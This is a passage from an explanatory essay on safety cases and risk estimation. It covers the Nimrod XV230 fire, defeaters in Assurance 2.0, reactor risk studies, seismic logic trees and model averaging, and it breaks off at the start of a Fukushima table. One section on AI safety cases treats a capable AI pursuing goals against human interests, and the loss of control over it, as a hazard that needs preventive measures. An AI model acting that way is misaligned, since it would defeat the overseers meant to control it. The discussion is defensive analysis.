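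A sceptical official could have discounted the result heavily and still found it alarming. Suppose the official gave the 13% estimate a model weight of only one tenth, and gave the other nine tenths to management's 1 in 100,000. The linear pool is then 1.3%, about 1,300 times management's figure. Waiting for a warmer day would not have made the shuttle safe, because the estimated risk at 60°F was still 2%. That is about what Feynman's most hopeful reading of the solid-rocket record suggests for a vehicle with two boosters. The reference class and the seal model therefore roughly agreed about ordinary weather, and the seal model added an estimate of how much more dangerous the cold would be.

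## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety argument that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all fourteen people on board. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since 1969. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had compiled a formal list of the Nimrod's hazards, which included the duct that started the fire. Nobody had argued against this flight beforehand, as Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching Challenger.

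### How the fire started

XV230 had just taken on 22,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker in mid-air. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* reports that about 90 seconds after refuelling, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another bay. Fire then broke through the hull, the cabin lost pressure, and the crew turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warnings, a Harrier pilot reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

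Fighting kept the RAF's Board of Inquiry away from the crash site, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared. The Board had to reconstruct the fire from a data recorder, part of a tape, witness accounts and evidence troops had collected. British and American accident investigators later confirmed its main conclusions.

The fire began in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside one of the fuel tanks, where a duct carried air at about 400 degrees. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, and some ten years later they connected it to an extra air-conditioning unit, which kept it hot during flight. In about 1989 they added permanent equipment for refuelling in mid-air. During refuelling, an overfull tank could release fuel through a relief valve just in front of the bay. The fuel could run back along the outside of the fuselage and get in again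 through joints and seals. On XV230, it probably reached the duct at a gap between two types of insulation. The bay had no fire detector or extinguisher, and the crew could not get to it.

The Board thought a leaking fuel coupling was as likely a source as an overflow, but a later inquiry found new evidence for the overflow. If that is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the accident, notes in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Checking each part for faults would therefore have missed the danger, which came from putting the parts so close together.

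### "Safe anyway"

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers break a main claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on patrol", into claims about fire, structure, engines and so on that are narrow enough to support with tests or records. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. From September 2002, regulations also required them for military aircraft.

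The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated how the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to his figures, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

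BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". For many of the open hazards, it recommended only further work. The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was both open and unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. The Ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

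Several entries were simply false, as the Military Aviation Authority sets out.

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation covered the duct | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

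If the leak estimate applied to a whole aircraft, the true rate was at least about a hundred times higher. At the estimated rate, the fleet would have needed to fly 26 million hours a year to have a leak every fortnight, but even thirty aircraft that never landed would fly only about 263,000. The maintenance crews could have corrected the figure from their own records. But in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped prepare the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

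Haddon-Cave blamed much of this carelessness on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Because of this assumption, the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by an aviation consultancy, lists "success-engendered optimism" among the parallels he drew with the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

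Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, it was compatible with a serious risk. If the risk of such a fire had been 2% a year, the fleet would still have had a 55% chance of going thirty years without one. Much of the record also came from when the aircraft were younger, before they had permanent refuelling equipment and before their heavy use over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. And the record contained warnings. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, crews had seen the relief valve release fuel during refuelling, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

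At the Challenger teleconference, the record of safe flights was an argument that the engineers could dispute, but with the Nimrod it was a background assumption that affected how carefully people read the hazard list. Giving the record a lower model weight would not have helped, because nobody was combining forecasts. The Nimrod needed a procedure that made people look for reasons why the aircraft might be unsafe and prevented them from approving it while a serious one remained unanswered.

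### Looking for reasons to doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), offer such a procedure, based on an idea of the philosopher Francis Bacon. In their view, a claim is justified only to the extent that people have removed the reasons for doubting it. They call these reasons *defeaters* and divide them into three types, which the Nimrod illustrates well:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim. Fuel from the relief valve can reach the hot duct, so the aircraft is not safe from fire.
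- An *undermining* defeater challenges the evidence. The figure of one leak in a million hours does not match the maintenance records.
- An *undercutting* defeater accepts the evidence but gives a reason why the conclusion may not follow. The fleet did fly for thirty years, but for much of that time without permanent refuelling equipment.

Goodenough and colleagues' own example is the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that its markings are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no user errors. They list six doubts. The reviewers may have looked at an old version of the design, or their process may have been poor. The logs may be inaccurate, or may cover too few trials. The users or the conditions may have been unusual. They treat the first four doubts as removed and the last two as outstanding, and write the result as 4|6, or "four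 out of six".

A score of 4|6 means that four of six doubts have been removed, not that the claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. They care mainly about the two doubts that remain, which is sensible because the total is easy to inflate. Someone who added ten silly doubts about the keypad and dismissed them all would raise the score to 14|16 without learning anything about the users or the conditions. Under this approach, a successful test counts only if it removes a particular doubt.

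A ferry's evacuation plan shows why many supporting arguments can't outweigh one unanswered defeater. Suppose the operator claims that everyone on board can escape by lifeboat and gives nine reasons, including that the boats have a seat for every passenger, inspectors have passed the hulls, the winches are new, the crew have their certificates, and the last five drills all went quickly. An officer then points out that if the ship leans by more than 20 degrees, the crew can't lower the boats on the higher side. Every drill took place in harbour on an upright ship, so all nine reasons can be true and half the passengers can still be left without a boat.

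If the ship would lean that far in 20% of serious accidents, evacuation would fail in at least 20% of them. Adding to the operator's nine supporting arguments would not change that, and neither would a sixth quick drill in harbour. As with the footbridge, averaging in reasons that don't address the danger would only understate it. The operator has to answer the officer, perhaps by showing that the ship would stay upright for long enough or by fitting enough seats on each side for everyone.

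The officer's point is decisive because it bears on the main claim. An expired certificate for one sailor would also be a defeater, but only of the argument from certificates. The operator could answer it by putting another sailor on duty or showing that the remaining crew were enough to launch the boats.

### Open doubts and acceptable ones

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the safety of computer systems, have turned this reasoning into a method called Assurance 2.0. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out its rules. Every claim is true, false or *unsupported*. A claim that rests on several narrower ones counts as true only if they are all true and the list of them is complete. A doubt attached to a claim is called a defeater. Until someone resolves it, that claim is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends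 on it, up to the main one. By this rule, the open entry for H73 alone would have left the claim that the Nimrod was safe unsupported.

They illustrate the rule with an electrician who argues that a new light is in working order because its bulb, switch and wiring all work. A sceptic objects that this list of reasons is incomplete, because any of the three parts might fail soon. The electrician answers the doubt about the bulb by showing that it is a long-life LED, but nobody has checked how long the switch and wiring will last, so the main claim is still unsupported. The electrician should now extend the argument to cover future failures.

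Developers can refute a defeater with evidence, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a *residual risk*. To accept it, they must justify in writing why the risk is tolerable, given its likelihood and impact. This lets them set aside risks too small to matter, such as a meteorite destroying the ferry's lifeboats, which has a negligible chance of happening, or paint flaking off the boats, which is certain to happen but won't stop anyone from escaping.

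Residual risks still need watching. The Ministry's team did something very similar when it rated H73 "Tolerable", and it badly misjudged the likelihood. Small risks also add up. If a developer accepts fifty independent one-in-a-thousand risks, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 5%.

Assurance 2.0 also lets people put a probability on their confidence in a case. They estimate the doubt in each narrower claim, meaning one minus their confidence in it, and add up the doubts to get the doubt in the claim above:

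$$\text{doubt in the main claim} = \sum_i (1 - \text{confidence}_i)$$

Adding the doubts from ten claims, each held with 99% confidence, gives 10% doubt in the main claim. This rule is cautious, because the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false, however the claims are related. It becomes severe in large cases. The doubts from a hundred such claims add up to 100%, so the rule guarantees no confidence in the main claim, although that claim would have a 37% chance of being true if the errors were independent.

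Bloomfield and colleagues use this number to see where more evidence would help, or how much evidence a less dangerous system can do without, but not to decide whether to accept a case. Strictly, they calculate it only once no doubts are open. This order matters because if the Nimrod's assessors had put numbers on their confidence while H73 was open, they would probably have chosen high ones, since they believed the aircraft was safe anyway. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes probability one of four tests of a case, alongside sound logic, active challenge and a review of the residual risks.

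### Can people keep inventing doubts?

If one unanswered doubt can block a project, a determined critic could block any project by continuing to raise doubts. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can in principle raise doubts forever, but reply that every safety argument is open to revision and that assessors always stop somewhere. Their method records where the assessors stopped and which doubts they left unanswered, so that other people can disagree. In practice, assessors stop when further doubts are no longer credible.

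A criticism is more credible if the critic can describe a mechanism. An engineer can't check "Something could go wrong in the dry bay", but can check whether fuel from the valve would run back along the fuselage, enter through a joint and touch the duct. Those checks might have shown that the worry was groundless. Assurance 2.0 lets people begin with a vague doubt, such as a feeling that something is missing, but they must then investigate it and either sharpen it into a specific defeater or dismiss it as unwarranted. How much further work the doubt deserves then depends on likelihood and impact.

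These replies deal with frivolous objections, but they work less well when the assessors are biased, because assessors decide what is credible. The people who graded the Nimrod's hazards assessed a specific failure mechanism and called it improbable. Haddon-Cave's remedies mostly concerned who does the assessing. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the writers would start from the dangers instead of from the conclusion that the system was safe.

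Requiring a mechanism means overlooking some real dangers that nobody can yet describe. A long record of safe operation in the same conditions is useful evidence about those dangers. The Nimrod's record could have supported a claim that unknown faults were rare, but it could not show that a known fault was safe.

### Safety cases for AI

The methods described so far assume that engineers understand the system well enough to list what could go wrong. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that this assumption is the main difficulty with machine learning. Developers train a system on examples and hope that if it handles those correctly, it will handle similar ones correctly too. The obvious undercutting defeater is that the new cases may differ in some way that matters. Engineers can't remove this defeater by inspecting the millions of numbers inside a large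 neural network, and tests cover only a small fraction of possible situations. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this sceptical position with the more hopeful one that testing, analysis and restrictions on use can provide some assurance. They see merit in both but concentrate on what the sceptics can offer.

The main proposal is to make the safety argument depend on something simpler than the learned system. For a self-driving car, this could be an emergency brake with a radar sensor and well-understood control rules. Engineers can make a strong case for the brake if they limit the claim to, for example, forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. However, the brake may stop the car for no reason, it may cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other hazards.

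Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding another learned system between the main driving system and the brake. Suppose the main system takes an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The intermediate system, which registers only an unknown obstruction, changes lanes early, so the brake never has to act. This system is meant to make emergencies less frequent. Nobody can give strong assurance for it, but the claim of safety doesn't depend on it. How much it helps depends on whether the two learned systems make different mistakes, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this is hard to establish in any particular case.

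General-purpose language models are harder to guard because their developers don't know everything people will use them for, and so can't list the specific hazards. Some tasks allow an external check. If a model writes a program, separate software may be able to prove that the program meets its specification, or find a counterexample and send the program back for another attempt. The safety argument then depends on the specification and the checking software. There is no equivalent check for most advice, persuasion and long-running computer work.

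Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that language models have no model of the world and are therefore completely unpredictable. This is the weakest part of their argument. They concede that implicit models may emerge in training, and the abilities of more recent systems make a complete absence of such models hard to believe. Their case for external guards doesn't depend on their claim about world models, only on the premise that nobody understands a large network well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour by inspection.

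They treat the possibility that a very capable AI system will pursue goals contrary to human interests as a hazard like any other. Developers should state what the system must not do, add measures to prevent it, and provide evidence that the measures work. For the more extreme dangers, though, they can suggest only voluntary or regulated vigilance by developers. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, a hazard without an effective measure against it leaves the main claim unsupported unless the developer accepts it as a residual risk. The impact of losing control of such a system would not be small, so the developer would have to show that losing control was very unlikely. A record of safe use by earlier and less capable systems would not be enough, for much the same reason that the Nimrod's early years provided little evidence about the safety of refuelling in mid-air.

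## Reactor risk studies: adding failure paths and handling rival models

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency by counting them, so since the 1970s American analysts have listed the ways a reactor's core could overheat and melt, calculated how often each would happen, and added up the results. They face a different problem when experts disagree about the physics of a single step, such as how a pump's seals behave without cooling, and they usually don't handle it by averaging the rival models.

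### Event trees and fault trees

The first full study of this kind was the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978, a review group for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, praised the team's methods but concluded that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The team also thought that smaller leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of the largest pipes, which regulators had concentrated on. This view gained support in 1979, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150 (1990), covered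 five plants and paid much more attention to uncertainty.

Both studies used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a safety measure may work or fail. Suppose that storms cut a plant off from the electricity grid once in 20 years. The diesel generators then fail to start one time in 1,000. If they fail, the staff have until the batteries run out to restore power, and they are too late one time in five. Multiplying along the branches gives the frequency of this accident:

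$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{100{,}000} \text{ per year}$$

A *fault tree* can supply the figure for the generators. It starts from a failure, such as "no power from the generators", and works backwards through the smaller failures that could cause it. Some cause it only in combination, such as faults in both generators when either one could do the job. Others are enough alone, such as contaminated fuel in a tank that both generators use. Analysts search the trees for every *failure path*, an event or combination of events that is enough to make the system fail.

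### Why the risks add

Suppose that analysts know of three paths to a core melt at a plant, with frequencies of 1, 2 and 3 in 100,000 a year. An engineer then finds a fourth. A pipe in the turbine hall could burst and flood the room that holds the electrical switches for all the cooling pumps, and the engineer estimates that this would melt the core once in 1,000 years. The core survives a year only if it escapes all four, so if the paths are independent the yearly risk is

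$$1 - (1-0.00001)(1-0.00002)(1-0.00003)(1-0.001) \approx 0.00106$$

That is almost exactly the sum of the four, or 1.06 in 1,000. The discovery has made the estimated risk nearly 18 times higher.

The average of the four numbers, about 0.27 in 1,000, is not the plant's risk of a core melt. If someone finds a fifth path with a frequency of one in a billion, the total risk rises very slightly, but the average falls by a fifth. The three small numbers are not evidence against the large one, because the rarity of long power cuts does not affect whether the pipe will burst.

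Analysts who doubt the engineer's mechanism can still include it, as the town did with the corrosion. If they give it a 10% chance of being real, it adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk and brings the total to 1.6 in 10,000, more than twice the original figure.

Probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the kind of study described here, can also add together the risks from whole classes of hazard, such as fires and earthquakes. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855, Revision 1), confirm that this is mathematically valid. But they warn that analysts often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about fires, because tracing every cable is expensive, and more realistic ones about mechanical breakdowns. This may make the total too high and exaggerate fire's share of the risk. They therefore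 want the separate figures to appear beside the total.

### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying probabilities, as in the power-cut example, requires care. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million demands. But a single cause can make both fail, such as a technician using the wrong lubricant, a shared manufacturing flaw, or a flood. Engineers call this *common-cause failure*.

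The simplest way to allow for it is the *beta-factor model*. Let $Q$ be the chance that one pump fails, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of its failures that come from causes affecting both pumps. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^2$$

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen at the same time by chance. If 10% of failures have shared causes, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so the pumps fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even if only 1% of failures have shared causes, the pumps fail together 11 times as often as they would if independent.

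A third identical pump would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion demands, but in the beta-factor model the figure stays at about 1 in 10,000 because a shared cause disables all of them. A pump of a different design, in another room and with its own power supply, would reduce the risk much more. Forecasts that share an assumption can also fail together, as pre-2008 forecasts for mortgage securities did.

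### Three kinds of uncertainty

Drouin and colleagues divide uncertainty about a reactor study into three kinds, and analysts handle each differently.

*Parameter uncertainty* concerns the numbers in a model, such as how often a valve sticks. Analysts give each number a range of possible values with a probability for each, carry these through the calculation, and compare the mean result with the NRC's guideline. In typical reactor studies, the mean is higher than 70% to 80% of the possible results because a few very high ones raise it.

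When two parts share the same failure data, multiplying their average failure rates can understate the chance that both fail, even if the parts fail independently. Suppose two valves of the same type have a failure rate that is equally likely to be almost zero or 2 in 1,000. The average rate is 1 in 1,000, and squaring it gives 1 in a million for a double failure. But if the true rate is 2 in 1,000, both valves have it, and they fail together 4 times in a million. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 2 in a million, twice the result from squaring the average. In an example from Drouin and colleagues with more realistic figures, ignoring this effect makes the double failure look 2.7 times rarer than it should.

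*Model uncertainty* arises when experts have no agreed way to represent some part of the plant. They may disagree about how the seals on a coolant pump fail when they overheat, or how likely operators are to make a mistake under stress. *Completeness uncertainty* concerns failure paths that the analysis leaves out. Analysts omit some paths knowingly, because they lack a method or think the contribution is tiny, while other paths are missing because nobody has thought of them.

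Analysts can handle model uncertainty by building several models into the study and weighting each by its credibility. Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical, and name NUREG-1150 and certain earthquake studies as notable exceptions. Analysts can skip the alternatives if the profession has a *consensus model*, one with a published basis that reviewers have checked and most practitioners use. If two supposed consensus models give clearly different results, neither qualifies.

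### Would a credible alternative change the decision?

When there is no consensus on which model to use, the analyst picks one and checks whether any credible alternative would change the decision. An alternative is credible if it has a sound technical basis and comes from people who know the subject. The disagreement can stay unresolved if the plant would remain within the NRC's guideline under every credible alternative. But if one of them would take the plant close to the guideline or past it, the uncertainty counts as *key*, and the company seeking the decision has to address it.

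Analysts often start by assuming that an event experts disagree about is certain to happen, then recalculating the plant's total risk. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a plant has an estimated core-damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year, and the highest acceptable figure is 5 in 100,000, so the risk can grow by a factor of about 1.7 before it reaches the limit. If treating the event as certain raises the total by less than that, no estimate of the event's probability could push the plant over the limit on its own, and the experts' disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

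If the total grows by more, the analyst looks for the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose the disputed event is a valve failure, which has a 1% probability in the study, and the core-damage frequency would rise to 9 in 100,000 if the valve were certain to fail. The frequency then reaches the limit when the valve's failure probability is about 34%. Experts only have to judge whether any credible model gives a probability above 34%, instead of agreeing on the right one.

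When one assumption affects several events, the analyst has to change them all at once. Two events that each look harmless alone may exceed the limit together, particularly if they involve systems that back each other up.

This test can give a different answer from a weighted average. Suppose the limit for the plant with the flood path is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the known paths come to 0.6 in 10,000. An analyst who gave the flood mechanism a weight of 3% would add 0.3 in 10,000 and conclude that the plant was within the limit. Under the test, the analyst would see that the risk is more than ten times the limit if the engineer is right, so someone would have to investigate the pipe, the drains and the switch room. A 3% weight can be a reasonable summary of what people believe today, but an analyst who relied on the weighted average would see no need to investigate further.

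### What follows when the answer is yes

A key uncertainty does not automatically rule out a proposal. In the later chapters of their guidance, Drouin and colleagues give the company three options, which it can combine.

The company can narrow the proposal. If its study doesn't cover fires, for example, it can leave all fire protection equipment unchanged. It can also improve the analysis by replacing a crude assumption with a better model and repeating the calculations. Or it can take compensating measures and monitor the results. It might post staff to watch for fires while a fire barrier is out of use, but it has to show that the measure works against the particular way a failure could happen. A watch can help with a fire that grows slowly, but is useless against a violent electrical arc. The company also may not use such measures as a substitute for developing a proper model.

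The NRC's staff then ask for more justification the closer the risk is to the guideline:

| Estimated risk | What the NRC's staff would usually do |
|---|---|
| At least about ten times below the guideline | Accept a simple argument that the uncertainties don't matter; no audit |
| Nearer, but still clearly below | Examine outside reviewers' findings more closely; an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly above or below | Expect compensating measures and probably audit the study |
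| Clearly above | Reject the proposal, unless it reduces the plant's overall risk |

If the estimate already challenges the guideline before anyone has considered alternative models, the company has to treat every relevant disagreement as key.

These rules put the burden of proof on the company that wants to act. Under them, Thiokol's engineers would have needed only a credible technical case against launching Challenger, and their managers would have had to answer it or wait for warmer weather. The result still depends heavily on who decides what is credible, which became a serious problem with Japanese tsunami estimates before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

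### Protection against paths nobody has found

None of this helps with a failure path that nobody has imagined. An analyst can handle a known omission, such as a fire that the study leaves out, by showing that its worst credible effect would be negligible or by adding it to the study. Drouin and colleagues accept that no calculation can do this for an unknown mechanism. They rely instead on safety margins, defence in depth and monitoring, which can work even when nobody knows what will go wrong.

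A *safety margin* is strength beyond what the expected conditions require. If a vessel can withstand twice its normal pressure, it will survive many surges whose causes the designers never considered. *Defence in depth* means having several layers of protection, so that one surprise is unlikely to defeat them all. A containment building holds in radioactive material whether the core melts because of a burst pipe, a power cut or a mistake in the control room. Engineers designed the containment at Three Mile Island with the rupture of a large pipe in mind, but it held in nearly all the radioactive material after an accident that began quite differently. *Monitoring* means watching how equipment behaves after a change, so that staff can notice an unexpected decline before it causes an accident.

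Each of these measures can fail. A thick vessel wall does not protect against a valve that opens by mistake, and a common cause can disable several layers at once. Monitoring helps only if people treat surprises as warnings, which NASA's managers did not do with the eroded O-rings. Engineers also have no reliable way to calculate how much these measures reduce the risk from unknown failure paths.

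### Earthquakes: when analysts do weight their models

Earthquake studies are an exception because the disagreements are too large and too central to set aside. Few reactor sites have records of strong shaking nearby, and experts can reasonably interpret the same faults and measurements differently. In the 1980s, two major studies of the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) that such differences came from the procedures people had used, not from technical disagreement. They were the members of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, and the procedure they recommended became known as the SSHAC process.

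Its results take the form of a *logic tree*, which looks like an event tree, but its branches are rival assumptions rather than possible events in a sequence. A plant's generators can start on one occasion and fail on the next, whereas a fault either can or cannot produce a magnitude 7 earthquake. Each branch has a weight, and the weights at each fork add up to 1.

*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies the same method to estimate how often an electricity grid's frequency will stray too far from normal. The first fork gives a weight of 0.60 to a model that represents the physics directly and 0.40 to a simpler model that needs a correction for bias. Later forks cover the amount of random variation, the pattern in which disturbances arrive and the effectiveness of the grid's automatic controls. One route through the tree takes the physics-based model (0.60), the middle value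 for random variation (0.50), disturbances that arrive independently (0.70) and the middle value for the controls (0.50). Its weight is the product of these, or 10.5%. The analysts calculate the risk along every route to get a spread of results as well as a weighted mean.

That mean is a linear pool, like the one for the footbridge. Pooling makes more sense here than it did for failure paths, because the branches are competing answers to the same question. We still need a way to choose the weights.

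### Why the weights are not votes

The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describes how a small team does this in the more elaborate studies. The team first collects all the relevant data, models and methods. Specialists discuss the data at one workshop, and supporters of rival models defend their models against criticism at another. The team then builds its own logic tree and presents it for challenge at a third workshop. A panel of independent reviewers follows the whole project and has to confirm that the team considered the evidence fairly and explained its choices.

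The aim is to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest value that is technically defensible.

Counting supporters would not achieve this. Suppose seven of ten seismologists prefer model A and three prefer model B. A vote would give A a weight of 70%. But if the seven all learned A from the same teacher, and B fits the records from the nearest fault better, the team may give B more weight. It must record its technical reasons for the weights and for leaving any model out. Its members must also judge all the models impartially, including their own. The team can also add a model that nobody has proposed, because the published models may cover too narrow a range.

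The NRC also tells teams not to give a small weight to a model they consider indefensible just to include everyone's ideas. Suppose the team's preferred model puts the chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the team gives a 1% weight to an indefensible model that puts it at 1 in 100. The weighted mean rises to about 1 in 9,000, and more than 90% of it comes from a model that nobody on the team believes. Because even a small weight can change the result this much, the team should either reject such a model and explain why, or accept it as defensible and take its consequences seriously.

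The process also includes precautions against common errors of judgement. People tend to overestimate the chance of an event when there is a "good story" about how it would happen, so a detailed warning can seem more probable than it is. A comfortable consensus can also mislead, because experts tend to be overconfident and to stay too close to the first number they see. The NRC therefore suggests that early calculations show results only relative to a baseline, so that experts can see which assumptions matter without becoming attached to a particular level of danger. It also advises teams not to write up their early models in detail, because people become reluctant to change a model they have put work into.

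The main weakness, which the NRC acknowledges, is that no test can prove that a team has captured the full range. The NRC adds that such a test would make the process unnecessary. Confidence in the result depends on how well the team followed the procedure and on the reviewers' judgement. Because the reviewers take part from early on, they are less likely to approve work they haven't read, as the Nimrod's adviser did. They could still overlook the same things as the team.

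Observations can provide a partial check. *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (2024), a paper on testing Europe's earthquake models, mentions a proposed procedure for dropping branches from a logic tree and reweighting the rest. But damaging earthquakes are rare at any one site, so evidence for such corrections accumulates slowly.

### The case against averaging

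Even carefully chosen weights can hide what a decision-maker most needs to know. Meyer and Johnson (2016), in *Application of a Hydrological Uncertainty Methodology to Nuclear Reactor Site Evaluations*, give an example from Bellefonte in Alabama, the site of two proposed reactors. To predict how high the groundwater would rise around the reactor buildings after construction, they built 16 models that differed in how they represented the rock layers, the amount of water soaking in from the surface and the depth of groundwater flow. They then fitted each model to measured water levels.

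They calculated a probability for each model with formulas that reward a good fit and penalise unnecessary complexity. Only four of the 16 models got a substantial probability, and these were neither the simplest nor the most complex. But the averaged prediction depended on which formula they used, and no formula has proved best in all cases. They concluded that considering the alternative models explicitly is probably more useful than averaging them, though averages are easy to calculate and analysts should consider them too.

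Builders would pack new material around the foundations, and nobody knew exactly how easily water would flow through it. Including this uncertainty in the study raised the upper estimate of the water level by as much as a foot. The material filled only a small part of the modelled area, but it was where the water level mattered. An analyst who concentrated on refining the weights of the 16 models could have missed this effect.

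*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* makes a broader case against averaging, using the models that insurers buy to price hurricane cover. One leading firm averages 13 models, some of which contradict each other. Hurricanes were less frequent in the 1970s and 1980s. In some models, this lull was part of a natural cycle and will return, while in others it happened because particles in the atmosphere, mostly from volcanoes, cooled the sea. An average of the two can look precise but hide a basic disagreement about the future.

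The weights are also unreliable. Firms usually set them by testing how well each model reproduces past hurricanes, but there are at most 120 years of usable records. British regulators expect insurers to hold enough money that they would go bust no more than once in 200 years, so the records may not include the disasters that matter most. There are also dozens of ways to score the models, and different scoring methods can favor different models. Some insurers said they distrust the average and multiply it by a safety factor, but have no principled way to choose the factor.

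The paper's alternative is to require more confidence as the stakes rise. The decision-maker uses nested ranges of probabilities instead of a single probability. A narrow range close to the best model is informative but could easily be wrong, while a wider one includes more of the models and deserves more confidence. The narrow range is enough for a minor decision. For a major one, the decision-maker uses a wider range and, under the rule the authors choose for their example, plans for the worst probability in it.

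One example is an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Ten models give a probability between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. Holding $100,000 in reserve costs the insurer $5,000 a year, in addition to the expected payout.

| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Range for moderately high stakes | 0.76%, the top of the range | $5,760 |
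| Range for the highest stakes | 0.91%, the top of the range | $5,910 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The paper gives all of these prices except the third, which follows from its figures. The insurer in the example faces moderately high stakes and charges $5,760, slightly more than the average would justify but much less than the arbitrary doubling. The figures illustrate how the method works, but they are not evidence that insurers who used it would do better.

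The method also requires someone to judge how high the stakes are, how much confidence they require, and which ranges deserve that confidence. If all the models share a flaw, even the widest range may deserve little confidence. The paper accepts that a cautious decision-maker would then need a range wider than any the models support, with little to indicate how wide it should be.

For the footbridge, the method would make the corrosion model either decisive or irrelevant. A collapse would cost $100 million, so the town would presumably want a range wide enough to include every credible estimate. If the corrosion model is credible, the range runs up to 60% and the town should rebuild, however many optimistic framings there are. If it isn't, the range leaves it out. An average would give the model partial weight instead. Under the worst-case rule, a persuasive but mistaken warning could cost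 the town $3 million. The town could reduce that danger by opening an anchorage and checking for corrosion before it decides.

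## The Fukushima tsunami estimate: a warning sent for further study

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and the cores of three reactors melted. In 2008, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres there, well above the ground the reactors stood on. Its managers left the figure unresolved and asked a committee of engineers to study the matter. The study was still going on when the tsunami came.

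### The rival estimates

TEPCO's final accident report, which is also the company's defence of its conduct, gives the history of the estimates. Its heights are relative to a reference level at the nearby port of Onahama. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 metres, and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood on a terrace at 4 metres.

| Estimate for Fukushima Daiichi | Date | Height |
|---|---|---|
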